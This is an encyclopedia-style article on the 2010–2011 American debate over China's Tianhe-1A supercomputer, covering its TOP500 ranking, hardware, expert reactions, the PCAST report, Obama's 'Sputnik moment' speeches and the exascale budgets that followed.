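# The American reaction to Tianhe-1A: the 2010–2011 "Sputnik moment" debate over Chinese supercomputing

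## What China built, and how it was ranked first

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designed the supercomputer Tianhe-1A for the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. In November 2010 it became the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Because most of its speed came from American chips, American specialists argued about what the ranking meant. President Obama mentioned the machine in his State of the Union address in January 2011.

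NUDT unveiled Tianhe-1A on 28 October 2010 at HPC China, a national conference in Beijing. Eddy (2010), in *Nvidia-Powered Tianhe-1A Supercomputer Is World's Fastest*, gave its speed as 2.507 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second). The wire story in The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese Supercomputer* added "if verified". But the American scientist who maintains the rankings had visited the machine the week before, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China's Tianhe-1A takes supercomputer crown from US* (2010), and he put it at about 1.4 times the speed of the top-ranked machine, Jaguar, built by the American firm Cray and located at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The November list from TOP500 (2010) ranked Tianhe-1A first, at 2.566 petaflops to Jaguar's 1.759.

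### What the ranking measures

The TOP500 list has come out twice a year since 1993. Four people compile it, two at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, one at the University of Tennessee and one at the University of Mannheim. They rank machines by a single test called Linpack, in which the computer solves a dense system of linear equations. The system has *n* equations in *n* unknowns, and almost every unknown appears in every equation. The computer uses a refined version of the method taught in schools, subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until a single unknown remains, then working backwards to find the rest.

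For *n* equations this takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the speed is that count divided by the running time. For example, TOP500's *Tianhe-1* entry, for NUDT's previous machine of 2009, lists a system of 2,240,000 equations and a speed of 563 teraflops. Solving that system takes roughly 7.5 × 10^18 operations, or about 3.7 hours at that speed.

Each machine's owners may choose the size of the problem and tune the software as much as they like. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* rules out lower-precision arithmetic and algorithms that need fewer operations, since either would inflate the rate. The best speed the owners reach is the machine's measured speed, Rmax.

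Next to it the list prints the peak speed, Rpeak, which nobody measures. It is a paper calculation: the operations each processor can complete per tick of its clock, times the ticks per second, times the number of processors. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares it to a "speed of light" for the machine, a limit that no program will exceed. Only the measured speed counts for rank. In June 2010 a Chinese machine called Nebulae had the highest peak on the list, well above Jaguar's, and still came second. (Eddy's launch-day story mistakenly had it first.)

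The tuning rules may also explain why sources give two different speeds for Tianhe-1A. The first reports all gave 2.507 petaflops, as did a 15 November press release from NVIDIA (2010), which made the graphics chips, although the official figure was by then 2.566. Neither TOP500's announcement nor the designers' paper explains the change, but the most likely reason is a later, better-tuned run. The higher figure increased the lead over Jaguar only slightly, from about 43% to 46%.

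### The parts of the machine

The designers, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2011), give the fullest description of the machine in *The TianHe-1A Supercomputer*. They date the project to 2005. The first petaflop-class version, Tianhe-1, followed in 2009 and ranked fifth in the world. In August 2010 the designers rebuilt it as Tianhe-1A, which filled 140 racks and took up 700 square metres.

Tianhe-1A has 7,168 compute nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors (14,336 in all) and one Nvidia M2050 graphics processor, or GPU. The Xeons are general-purpose chips that run the operating system, manage the node's resources and do the less regular parts of a calculation. The M2050 has 448 simple arithmetic units and is suited to work that repeats the same operation on many numbers.

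Linpack is that kind of work because most of its running time goes into multiplying large blocks of numbers, and that share grows with the size of the system of equations. Slides from NVIDIA (2010) describe a GPU version of the benchmark in which a software library intercepts each of these multiplications and splits it between the GPUs and the Xeon cores, so that both work at once.

Each node's two Xeons can together perform at most 140.64 billion operations per second and its GPU 515 billion, a total of 655.64 billion. Across 7,168 nodes, that gives a peak speed of 4,700 teraflops, listed as 4,701 in the TOP500 table. The GPUs provide nearly four-fifths of it. Without them, the machine's peak would have been about 1,000 teraflops, well below Jaguar's measured speed, so first place depended on the Nvidia chips.

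One of the machine's two Chinese parts was the FT-1000, an eight-core processor that NUDT designed itself. Tianhe-1A had 2,048 of them, in 1,024 service nodes where users log in, compile their programs and submit jobs. The FT-1000s added nothing to the ranking. The blogger mrb (2010), in *Introducing Tianhe-1A*, noted on launch day that both the measured and the peak speed left them out. The TOP500 table supports this, because its count of 186,368 cores exactly matches the total for the Xeons and GPUs alone. Still, Yang and colleagues listed the chip among their key breakthroughs, and they wrote that the next Tianhe would use a domestic successor, the FT-2000.

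The other Chinese part, the interconnect, mattered more to the result. It is the network that carries data between nodes. In a Linpack run, nodes that finish eliminating a block of unknowns must send the results to other nodes before those can update their share of the equations, so a slow network leaves processors idle. NUDT designed both the chip that connects each node to the network and the chip that routes the traffic. It arranged the switches as a "fat tree", a branching layout with more capacity near the trunk to prevent bottlenecks between distant nodes. Each connection carried 160 gigabits per second, counting both directions, with a delay of 1.57 millionths of a second.

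Jack Dongarra, the Tennessee computer scientist who introduced the Linpack benchmark and helps compile the list, thought the interconnect was the machine's most distinctive feature. In an interview for SIAM News' *Chinese Supercomputer Emerges at Head of Latest Top500 List* (2010), he said it was twice as fast as the version of InfiniBand, the standard commercial network, that many supercomputers then used. Nebulae had the same mix of Intel and Nvidia chips but used ordinary InfiniBand. Dongarra also said the Chinese had given him all the design information he asked for.

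### Tianhe-1A beside Jaguar

The table lists the top five machines of November 2010. The speeds and power figures are from TOP500, and the other two columns were calculated from them by division.

| Machine | Country | GPUs | Measured speed (teraflops) | Peak speed (teraflops) | Measured as share of peak | Power (megawatts) | Measured megaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | China | yes | 2,566 | 4,701 | 55% | 4.04 | 635 |
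| Jaguar | US | no | 1,759 | 2,331 | 75% | 6.95 | 253 |
| Nebulae | China | yes | 1,271 | 2,984 | 43% | 2.58 | 493 |
| Tsubame 2.0 | Japan | yes | 1,192 | 2,288 | 52% | 1.40 | 852 |
| Hopper | US | no | 1,054 | 1,289 | 82% | 2.91 | 362 |

Tianhe-1A reached 55% of its peak speed on the benchmark, and Jaguar reached 75%. The Chinese machine's peak speed was twice Jaguar's, but its measured speed was less than one and a half times as high. Its lower efficiency seems to come from its use of GPUs rather than from inexperience. Japan's Tsubame, which also used GPUs, did slightly worse, while the seven machines in the top ten without GPUs all reached at least 75%.

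The trade publication HPCwire, in a passage that UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) reprinted on its website, blamed the trouble on the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the rest of each node. The GPU can calculate faster than this link can supply it with data, and managing the transfers also takes up time on the ordinary processors. NUDT's engineers had already met this problem on the earlier Tianhe-1. *Optimizing Linpack Benchmark on GPU-Accelerated Petascale Supercomputer* describes software that hides the delay by overlapping the transfers with the arithmetic. The code reached 70% of peak on a single compute element but 47% across the whole machine, so a good part of the loss seems to have come from making thousands of nodes work together.

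GPU machines have since narrowed the gap, though unevenly. On the June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026), the American machine Aurora reaches 51% of its peak and Germany's JUPITER Booster reaches 82%.

In return, GPUs offered energy efficiency. Tianhe-1A drew 4.04 megawatts to Jaguar's 6.95 and did about two and a half times as much Linpack arithmetic per watt, even though nearly half its peak performance went unused. This efficiency was arguably more important than the ranking for anyone planning a machine hundreds of times larger, because at that scale the electricity bill becomes a main constraint on the design.

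It is less clear whether the measured lead would carry over to scientific work. Early in 2011, Thom Dunning, director of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, pointed out in *The “most powerful computer in the world”* that few scientific programs could yet make full use of GPUs. Many of these programs spend their time waiting for data from memory, which Linpack hardly tests. He expected Jaguar to beat Tianhe-1A "by a substantial margin" on most existing applications.

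Dunning offered no timings to support this, and he had a stake in the question, since NCSA was about to install a machine called Blue Waters that he thought deserved the title whatever its Linpack score. His point about software was still sound for 2010, except for programs written with GPUs in mind. In June 2011, for example, scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a molecular simulation that ran on all 7,168 of Tianhe-1A's GPUs at 1.87 petaflops. American laboratories were also moving toward GPUs, and Oak Ridge's next big machine, Titan, was to combine them with CPUs.

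Jaguar was also ageing. The Register's *Top 500 supers* estimated that Oak Ridge could have doubled the machine's speed and kept it in first place by upgrading to the newer processors and network that Cray and its chip supplier AMD were already selling.

### The other 499 machines

China held first place, but the United States had more than half of the systems on the list and over six times as many as China. TOP500's *China Grabs Supercomputing Leadership Spot in Latest Ranking of Worlds Top 500* (2010) lists 275 American systems and 42 Chinese ones, while TOP500's *Highlights* (2010) lists 274 and 41. The compilers did not explain the discrepancy. The United States also had five of the top ten systems and half of the top fifty, which included five Chinese systems.

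The trend favoured China, however. It had added 17 or 18 systems since June, when it had 24, and had passed Japan, France, Germany and Britain to become the second-largest user. The American count had slipped from 282. Counting systems is a blunt measure, since a machine of 31 teraflops, the minimum for entry that November, counts as much as Tianhe-1A.

Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley, another of the list's compilers, had spoken in Washington on 12 October, about two weeks before the unveiling. In his slides, *Current State of HPC in the United States* (Simon, 2010), he called the country the "undisputed world leader" in supercomputing hardware, software and applications. He also warned that the move to exascale machines, a thousand times faster than petaflop machines, would be disruptive enough to let other countries take the lead. Tianhe-1A fitted that warning rather well, though it did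 not refute his claim of American leadership.

### Two precedents

Americans could compare the news with two earlier shocks. The older and more famous was Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. The satellite did little more than transmit a radio signal, but the rocket that launched it implied that Soviet missiles could reach the United States. Within a year, the Eisenhower administration had set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA), and Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded science, mathematics and language teaching. A "Sputnik moment" has since meant a rival's visible technical success that people say calls for a national response.

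The closer parallel was Japan's Earth Simulator, which took first place on the TOP500 in 2002 and was several times faster than the American machine it displaced. The US government responded with a task force on reviving high-end computing, a National Research Council report on the future of supercomputing, and new money for the Department of Energy's laboratories. By November 2004 the United States had regained first place with IBM's BlueGene/L, but IBM had begun work on that machine before the Earth Simulator ran, so alarm over the Japanese machine did not prompt it. Simon did credit the report and the task force's plan with the strong American position of 2010, and Jaguar was housed in an Oak Ridge facility that the Department of Energy had founded in 2004 as part of the response.

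Simon and Dongarra thought the comparison with Japan's Earth Simulator was partly misleading, because the Earth Simulator was a single, hugely expensive machine with no programme of successors. Simon called it a "Black Swan". China's total computing power on the list had been climbing for ten years, and Dongarra expected Tianhe-1A to be one of a series.

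## The experts' dispute, October to December 2010

The New York Times reported on Tianhe-1A on its front page on 28 October 2010, in Ashlee Vance's *China Wrests Supercomputer Title From U.S.* (2010). The people Vance interviewed already held most of the positions that specialists would defend for the rest of the year. Wu-chun Feng, a supercomputing researcher at Virginia Tech, was the most alarmed. He said that American dominance of the field was "at risk" and that one could argue this "hits the foundation of our economic future." But he was not surprised. Japan had caught people off guard in 2002, but with China, he said, "you could see this one coming."

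Mark Seager, a computing chief at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, made claims about as strong as Feng's. He told the Wall Street Journal that the machine was a "game-changer" and a sign that economic competitiveness was moving from West to East (Clark 2010, *Chinese Supercomputer Likely to Prompt Unease in U.S.*). Neither man explained how a faster Linpack run in Tianjin would harm the United States. The director of Argonne National Laboratory offered an explanation in an opinion piece that November, arguing that the best scientists go where the best machines are and that a country that loses a generation of them suffers the effects for decades. He wanted "a substantial national investment" in exascale computing, which his own laboratory was helping to plan.

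Jack Dongarra was worried too, but about American neglect of software. In CNET's *Is China a supercomputer threat?* (2010), he called Tianhe-1A a "wake-up call" and said "We're losing an advantage." A few days later he told SIAM News that "This isn't a race" and that the machine was only a sign that China was serious about using supercomputers for science and industry. Dongarra, who had spent much of his career writing numerical libraries, compared a fast computer to a race car, which is no use without a driver. He thought Washington paid for the hardware and neglected the compilers, numerical libraries and application programs. On that view, the United States had a problem whether or not it held first place.

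The government's first response was calm. Steven Koonin, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, published a blog post on 29 October, which insideHPC's *DOE's Koonin Focuses on Leadership as Chinese Accelerate Efforts* (2010) quotes at length. He wrote that he was leading the planning for exascale machines, which would need new hardware and software to save energy and survive component failures. He also described a recent meeting with more than 70 leaders from universities, industry, government and the laboratories on using simulation to make the country more competitive. insideHPC was pleased that he had dropped the "language of crisis" he had used in a June editorial.

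Steven Wallach, a well-known computer designer, played down Tianhe-1A's first place, comparing it to the four-minute mile: "The world didn't stop. This is just a snapshot in time." He also pointed out that laboratories spend weeks tuning their machines for the benchmark, and that a good score does not guarantee good performance on researchers' specialised jobs. He was right that the ranking was temporary, as a Japanese machine three times as fast took first place in June 2011. In The Week's *How powerful is China's supercomputer?*, Azer Bestavros of Boston University wondered whether any single machine was the right thing to measure when so much computing was moving to distributed systems and the cloud.

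The most cynical reaction came from Norman Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, who worked on parallel processing. In *China's supercomputer*, an email newsletter of 31 October, Matloff (2010) wrote that the machine was "just not a big deal". He compared it to the world's tallest skyscraper, which anyone can build with enough money and engineers. He predicted that immigration lawyers would use the news to demand green cards for foreign students, universities to demand research money, and industry to demand tax breaks and more visas for foreign workers.

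The prediction about research money came true almost at once. The Computing Research Association's *China Leaps into Supercomputing Lead* (2010) said that China's "long-term commitment to IT research is beginning to pay serious dividends". In Thibodeau's *How China may spur U.S. supercomputing* (2010), a Computerworld report from the November conference where the list came out, the analyst Addison Snell said there was "no way" Congress would not respond to the headlines. But Matloff had a cause of his own. He used his newsletter to campaign against the import of foreign engineers, and he went straight on to use Tianhe-1A as an argument for that campaign.

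### What the American chips showed

Almost everyone mentioned that Tianhe-1A did its calculations on American chips, but they drew quite different conclusions from it.

Some found this reassuring because it meant the United States still led in the part that was hardest to make. Dona Crawford, who ran computing at Livermore, argued this way in February 2011, when the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco asked her whether China had surpassed the United States. In her answer, reprinted in *Dona Crawford addresses China's rise as supercomputing power* (Johnston, 2011), she said that China had done so on the TOP500 list but not overall. She said American companies had built 90% of the systems on the list, and the United States had spent six decades working on the surrounding software and applications, compared with one for China.

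The published figures support Crawford on processors. *China – A New Power in Supercomputing Hardware*, an Institute for Defense Analyses paper by Alspector, Brenner and colleagues, lists NUDT's own FT-1000 at 8 billion operations per second for 50 watts. Each Xeon in Tianhe-1A could do about 70 billion, and each Nvidia GPU 515 billion. Replacing the GPUs alone would have taken some 460,000 FT-1000s, drawing about 23 megawatts, nearly six times the power of the entire machine. Crawford had weaker evidence for calling her country the "undisputed world leader" in hardware, software and applications. She cited two reports, from 2004 and 2006, which were too early to offer much evidence about China in 2010.

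A lead in chips, however, gives little protection if the chips are for sale. Mark Hahn (2010), in *China Wrests Supercomputer Title From U.S.*, a mailing-list thread named after the Times story, wrote that "you get exactly the rank on top500 that you pay for." Horst Simon likewise told the Journal that American customers could presumably build an equally fast system from the same parts. A government could afford the price, which NPR's *China's Supercomputing Goal*, a radio report of August 2011, gave as $60 million.

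Nebulae used similar chips and an ordinary network, so it allows a rough test of Hahn's claim. According to NVIDIA, it had 4,640 GPUs, and it reached 1.27 petaflops. With Tianhe-1A's 7,168 GPUs and the same speed per GPU, it would have reached about 1.96 petaflops, ahead of Jaguar's 1.76. This estimate is a little high, since large machines tend to lose efficiency as they grow, but it suggests that a buyer with enough money could have taken first place in November 2010 without designing anything. That makes the American origin of the chips less reassuring, but it also makes the loss of first place less alarming.

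Dongarra saw the interconnect as the real achievement. He told CNET that NUDT's position was similar to Cray's, since Cray also bought its processors from others and contributed a very fast network, software and integration. Oak Ridge could not have designed such a network: "We don't make computers. We buy computers and use them." Judging by the comparison with Nebulae, Tianhe-1A's better network and tuning together added perhaps 0.6 petaflops, which increased China's lead but probably did not decide the ranking.

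The network was also less unusual than the phrase "twice as fast as InfiniBand" might suggest. Yang and colleagues describe each connection as eight lanes of 10 gigabits per second in each direction, while the usual InfiniBand link of the time had four lanes at that rate. Shainer (2010), in the same thread, compared it to an eight-lane InfiniBand link and said its switches had few ports. He worked for Mellanox, which sold InfiniBand, so he had no reason to favour a competing network. Even so, few organisations anywhere could design such a network and make it work across thousands of nodes, which made it better evidence of Chinese ability than the ranking was.

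China depended on American processors, but Dongarra told the Times that it had long been working on processors to compete with Intel's, and he expected them to be ready "in a year or two". Crawford warned that China aimed to build supercomputers entirely from its own technology.

Dongarra's forecast was half right. In 2011 the Times reported a supercomputer with Chinese-designed and Chinese-made processors that ran at about 40% of Tianhe-1A's speed, according to China Digital Times' *China trade surge*. The table by Alspector and colleagues lists its chip, the ShenWei 1600, at 140 billion operations per second for 70 watts, more per watt than the Intel desktop chip beside it. But NUDT's next machine, Tianhe-2 of 2013, still used Intel "for the main compute part", as Dongarra said in eWeek's *China's Intel-Powered Tianhe-2 Now the World's Fastest Supercomputer*. A computer with Chinese processors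 did not take first place until June 2016, according to Feldman's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (2016). China had already been developing one of its processor families, Godson, for about a decade when Tianhe-1A appeared.

### How Intel and Nvidia sold their part

Nvidia and Intel both publicized their part in Tianhe-1A. Nvidia's press release of 28 October, which SlashGear's *Tianhe-1A Supercomputer Breaks World Record With NVIDIA GPUs* (2010) reprints, had the headline "NVIDIA Tesla GPUs Power World's Fastest Supercomputer". Intel (2010) announced on 14 November that its processors were "at the heart" of the machine, that it had "worked closely" with the Tianjin centre, and that first place was "a source of great pride".

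Nvidia also used the alarm in the United States. Andy Keane, who ran its supercomputing business, warned in a 2010 opinion piece that the country could lose its competitive edge by adopting GPUs too slowly. HPCwire conceded that this "could easily be construed as self-serving" but agreed that China and Japan had moved faster.

Searches found no one who called for limits on such sales in 2010, though the idea was not new. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* discusses controls on computer exports that Congress had enacted in a defence act for 1998. In 2015, the Commerce Department stopped sales to NUDT and three Chinese supercomputing centres, as eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reported.

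### The presidential advisers reject an arms race

The most carefully considered contribution to the dispute came in December from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists, engineers and executives who advise the White House. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010) reviewed all federal research on computing and networking, and included a section on supercomputers. The report mentions the new Chinese machine, but it was not a hurried response to the headlines, since the council had seen an essentially identical version in November.

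PCAST's first objection was to the benchmark. Linpack measures arithmetic speed on one classical problem, but the government also needed computers that could search huge collections of data, respond in real time or trace connections through a network of records. The council thought a new benchmark, Graph500, would be more relevant to that last kind of work. It also noted that faster processors barely help on problems where processors spend longer exchanging data than calculating. The council therefore treated a fast interconnect as a defining feature of a supercomputer, which is fairly close to Dongarra's view of Tianhe-1A.

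The council declined to propose a better ranking because needs were too varied, and technical bottlenecks changed too quickly, for any small set of fixed measures. It added that the most valuable breakthroughs might come in directions nobody was measuring. It was happy for individual programmes to have numerical targets, such as power consumption, time between failures or the time it takes to write a program, but objected to judging the whole country's position by them.

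The council's second objection was the cost. A "single-minded focus" on leading in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), it wrote, was "probably not in our national interest". Such an "arms race" could be very expensive, and buying current machines could "crowd out" the basic research on future ones that might let the United States "leapfrog" other countries. The council expected that research to be hard, because chips were running into limits on heat, data movement and eventually the size of atoms.

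The report's best example of what research can do comes from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 could be solved in about one minute with those of 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. One problem of one kind proves little about computing in general, but it shows how much progress a country could overlook by counting only its hardware.

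The council thought, however, that it "would be imprudent" to fall "significantly behind" on benchmarks with "demonstrable practical significance", and it warned separately against falling behind in deploying machines that meet critical needs. It never said how far behind is too far, or whether Linpack has enough practical significance to count, so someone who shared Feng's fears could accept the whole passage and still ask for a bigger machine. Elsewhere in the section, the council sounded much like the alarmed camp, insisting that America must not allow itself "to ride in the tailwind of other countries".

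Members of the working group behind the PCAST report spoke more bluntly in public than they had in the report. David Shaw, whose research company had built a specialised computer for simulating molecules, presented the findings at a White House briefing. The Computing Research Association's *White House Offers Strong Show of Support for PCAST IT R&D Findings* quotes him as calling the contest "an arms race we don't really find beneficial". He and Ed Lazowska, the group's co-chairs, said that finishing first was exceptionally expensive and did not guarantee a useful machine. The association summarised this as a call to "abandon the competition", which is stronger than anything in the report.

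William Gropp, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who had helped draft the report, defended it in January 2011 in *High-performance computing in the PCAST Report* (Gropp, 2011). He wrote that Linpack stresses "just one part of a system" and neglects how fast data can move through it, which is often more important. He argued that the goal should be "sustained performance", the ability to compute well on a wide range of problems. He also warned that if designers merely scaled up existing technology, the next few generations of machines would cost so much that too little money might remain to invent their replacements.

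These were sound technical arguments, and specialists had made them about Linpack for years. But the people making them now had interests of their own. Gropp was a principal investigator on Blue Waters, in which Dunning also had a stake. Lazowska also chaired a body within the Computing Research Association, and the report as a whole asked for at least $1 billion a year for new computing research. Matloff had expected universities to ask for research money by playing up the Chinese machine, but they also asked for it while playing the machine down.

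### What people did with the machine

When NPR's Louisa Lim went to Tianjin in 2011, she found that Chinese scientists were also arguing about whether Tianhe-1A was useful for real work. Cao Jianwen, a software expert at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called it a "games machine". He said its publicists had said it was number one, "but you can't use the GPUs". Paying customers ran their programs only on the Intel processors, he said, and most users of the centre came from animation and games.

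Liu Guangming, the centre's director, dismissed this. He pointed to work with the state oil company CNPC, which had run its own software on the machine, and said this contribution to the country's energy was "enough for me". Other sources agree that the oil industry used it. TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010* mentions petroleum exploration and the simulation of large aircraft, and Yang and colleagues add fields including weather forecasting and biomedical research. But Liu did not say whether CNPC's software used the GPUs, which was the point of Cao's complaint.

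Taken literally, Cao's claim was false. Two months before NPR's report, other researchers at his academy had announced the molecular simulation that used every GPU in the machine. It modeled crystalline silicon, the material of solar panels. In *GPU Supercomputing Accelerates China's Solar Energy Research* (2011), NVIDIA advertised it as the fastest simulation of its kind, with 110 billion atoms to the previous record's 49 billion and five times the speed. HPCwire reported that the run took three hours and that the GPU code was only about 2,000 lines long. It called the result "arguably much more significant" than first place on the list.

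The researchers' abstract, *MD Simulations with Petaflops Sustainable Performance for Trans-Scale Study*, gives the speed as 1.87 petaflops in single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits. Linpack requires double precision, about sixteen digits, which the M2050 computes at half the speed. HPCwire therefore overstated the Chinese machine's relative speed when it compared this figure with Jaguar's 1.76 petaflops on Linpack. HPCwire also called the run the fastest ever by a real application, although its own footnote lists 1.9 petaflops for a simulation of superconductors on the upgraded Jaguar.

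The silicon run was also close to an ideal case for GPUs, since it applied the same simple calculation to an enormous number of atoms. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2012) wrote another program for Tianhe-1A's GPUs, also a molecular simulation. Cao's description was probably fair for customers with ordinary software, who could use only the Xeons and so had a slower machine than Jaguar.

Dongarra told NPR that it was too early to know whether the machine would be a white elephant. He said China had its race car and now had to build something around it. Chinese computer scientists told NPR that only about a tenth of their government's supercomputing spending went to software.

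## The "Sputnik moment" speeches and the money that followed

The Obama administration first compared China's progress to Sputnik in a speech about clean energy, a month after specialists began arguing about Tianhe-1A. Energy Secretary Steven Chu gave the speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 29 November 2010. In his slides, the Department of Energy's *Is the Energy Race our new “Sputnik” Moment?* (2010), he asked for a long-range energy policy and more federal money for energy research. Tianhe-1A takes up one line of the thirty slides, between nuclear reactors and high-speed rail in a list of Chinese achievements. Chu also listed differences from 1957. He thought the United States had much to gain from working with China on energy, and he saw China as a market for American technology.

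The Department of Energy's press release lists seven technologies in which the country had to innovate or risk falling far behind. Supercomputing comes last, and the department expressed the least concern about it. It still claimed "unrivalled expertise" in using such machines, and said only that America must keep improving their speed and capacity.

Obama (2010) made the same comparison a week later, on 6 December, at a community college in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. Some of the students he met there were retraining after losing jobs in textiles and furniture, and he spoke mostly about competition for jobs. He said that China had "the fastest trains and the fastest supercomputer in the world". He then retold the story of Sputnik and said that "our generation's Sputnik moment is back". He wanted the country to spend 3% of its national income on research and development, and much of the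 research to be on clean energy.

### What Obama said in January

The State of the Union address of 25 January 2011 had a far larger audience, and its references to the computer and Sputnik were further apart. In the official text, Obama's *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2011), the computer comes early, in a passage on changes in the world economy. Obama said that China and India were educating their children longer and investing in research, and that China had recently become home to the largest private solar research facility and "the world's fastest computer". He then reassured his listeners that America still had the largest economy and the best universities.

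The line "This is our generation's Sputnik moment" came seven paragraphs after that sentence. By then Obama was talking about federal support for research, and he used the line to introduce his coming budget, which would invest in "biomedical research, information technology, and especially clean energy technology". His examples were solar shingles, fuel made from sunlight and electric cars. He mentioned supercomputers once more, when he praised Oak Ridge, the home of Jaguar, for using them to get more power out of nuclear plants.

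Obama did not call Tianhe-1A a Sputnik moment, though people often say he did. It is fair to say that he used the computer as one example of the competition that called for a Sputnik-like response, and the December speech supports this better than the January one. People confused the two claims almost immediately. Five days after the January speech, the Los Angeles Times' *Will Obama’s ‘Sputnik moment’ fly?* summed up his appeal by saying that China had the fastest computer and the fastest trains, although the line about trains came from the December speech in Winston-Salem. Others did not mention the computer. Schmemann (2011), in *America’s Sputnik Moment*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, took the speech to be about Asia's rise in general.

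The solar laboratory in the same sentence was an odd example of Chinese strength. Chu's slides describe it as the work of "an American company", in Xi'an. Obama also said in December that the company was American, but he left that out in January. Neither man named the company, but the description fits Applied Materials, a California maker of equipment for producing chips and solar panels, which opened a solar research centre in Xi'an in 2009. Obama's two examples of China's advance were therefore an American firm's laboratory and a computer that owed most of its speed to American chips, which made them weaker evidence of Chinese invention than his audience probably assumed. They still suited his argument, because he was worried about where jobs and research would go, and the laboratory showed an American company moving its research to China.

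### The replies

The Los Angeles Times doubted that Washington could repeat its response to Sputnik. In 1957 the federal government had a surplus of $2.6 billion, while in 2011 it faced a deficit of nearly $1.5 trillion and a divided Congress. In his 2011 State of the Union address, Obama also proposed freezing annual domestic spending for five years, as AIP's *President Highlights Innovation and Education in His State of the Union* (2011) noted, so new money for research would have to come from other programs.

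The newspaper also found economists who thought the comparison was wrong. Stephen Roach of Yale, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, said that "China's not beating us from a technological view" and that America's trouble was too much consumption and debt and too little saving. Hu Xingdou of the Beijing Institute of Technology said that Westerners in a crisis sometimes exaggerate other people's success. He thought the Chinese system lacked creativity and would need reform before it could truly overtake the American one.

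The public was more inclined to believe in Chinese superiority. In a Pew poll that January, almost half of Americans named China as the world's leading economic power and 31% named the United States, although China's economy was about a third the size of America's. Before the financial crisis, more had named the United States. A fast Chinese computer fitted what many voters already thought, which may be why it was useful in a speech.

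From the left, The Nation's *The 'Sputnik Moment' That Wasn't* argued that Obama had chosen competitiveness as a theme because it would offend nobody, including the new Republican majority in the House. The magazine said that high unemployment and the housing bust came from a financial crash, and that better technology would fix neither. It added that the original Sputnik scare was partly an illusion, since the Soviet lead in rockets soon disappeared but Americans kept believing in a "missile gap" for years. The claim about Obama's motives is hard to prove, but the economic argument is sound, since the Tianjin supercomputer had not caused the recession.

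Neither of the best-known Republican replies mentioned computing. Ryan (2011), chairman of the House Budget Committee, talked about debt in the *Republican Party Response to President Obama's "Address Before a Joint Session"*. He did not mention China or Sputnik, and his one remark on innovation was that relying on bureaucracy to produce it "has never worked".

Sarah Palin, the party's vice-presidential candidate in 2008, did answer the Sputnik line. She told Fox News that the Soviet Union had won the race into space but ran up so much debt that it collapsed, according to the transcript in Mediaite's *Sputnik and Spudnuts*. She said America instead needed a "spudnut moment", named after a family-owned doughnut shop in Washington state that had never looked to the government for a bailout. Mediaite objected that she had the analogy backwards, because Obama was asking Americans to copy their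 own reaction to Sputnik. Still, she clearly objected to the spending, as did Ryan.

### The exascale request

In his 2012 budget, submitted in February 2011, Obama asked Congress for $126 million for exascale computing, compared with $24 million for "extreme scale" computing the year before, according to eWeek's *Obama Requests $126M for Exascale Supercomputing Projects* (2011). About $91 million was for the Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for the supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, and $36 million was for the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. A department spokesman told Channel Daily News that no earlier budget had used the word "exascale", so part of the fivefold rise may come from new labelling.

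The budget for the Office of Science's whole computing programme is a steadier measure. The table shows four of its lines and the total, in millions of dollars. The Energy Department drew up the 2011 request before anyone in Washington had heard of Tianhe-1A and the 2012 request afterwards.

| | 2010 spending | 2011 request (February 2010) | 2012 request (February 2011) | 2012 enacted (December 2011) |
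|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest machines (Oak Ridge and Argonne) | 128.8 | 158.0 | 156.0 | 156.0 |
| Hardware research and prototypes | 16.0 | 10.1 | 35.8 | 30.0 |
| Partnerships on scientific software | 49.5 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 44.3 |
| Applied mathematics | 43.7 | 45.5 | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| Whole programme | 383.2 | 426.0 | 465.6 | 440.9 |

eWeek described the 2012 request as a 21% increase over 2010, which is correct, but the department had already asked for roughly half of that increase in February 2010. The new part was about $40 million. Nearly two-thirds of it went to hardware research, mainly partnerships with manufacturers on memory, power use and recovery from component failures. The request for the largest machines actually fell by $2 million. If Tianhe-1A influenced this budget, it did not lead the department to ask for more money to build a bigger computer.

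The Department of Energy's budget document, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, describes the Chinese machine as the first of a new kind of hybrid computer that is harder to program, and hardly treats it as a rival. The department argued that American scientists would need new software for such machines because companies that made the chips for games and video would not write it. It also cited the advice of PCAST, the president's science advisers, to balance purchases of computers against basic research. It described the new projects as additions to investments it had begun in 2010.

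### What was already planned

American planning for exascale machines was more than three years old when NUDT unveiled Tianhe-1A. Hitchcock (2011) gives the dates in *FY 2012 Budget Request to Congress for DOE’s Office of Science*. The Department of Energy held public meetings from April to June 2007 and, from November 2008, a series of workshops on what climate scientists, physicists, biologists and weapons designers would do with such a computer. An outside panel reported in January 2010 that there were "compelling needs" for one. A second advisory body accepted its final report on 9 November 2010, after the unveiling, but had already submitted two interim versions.

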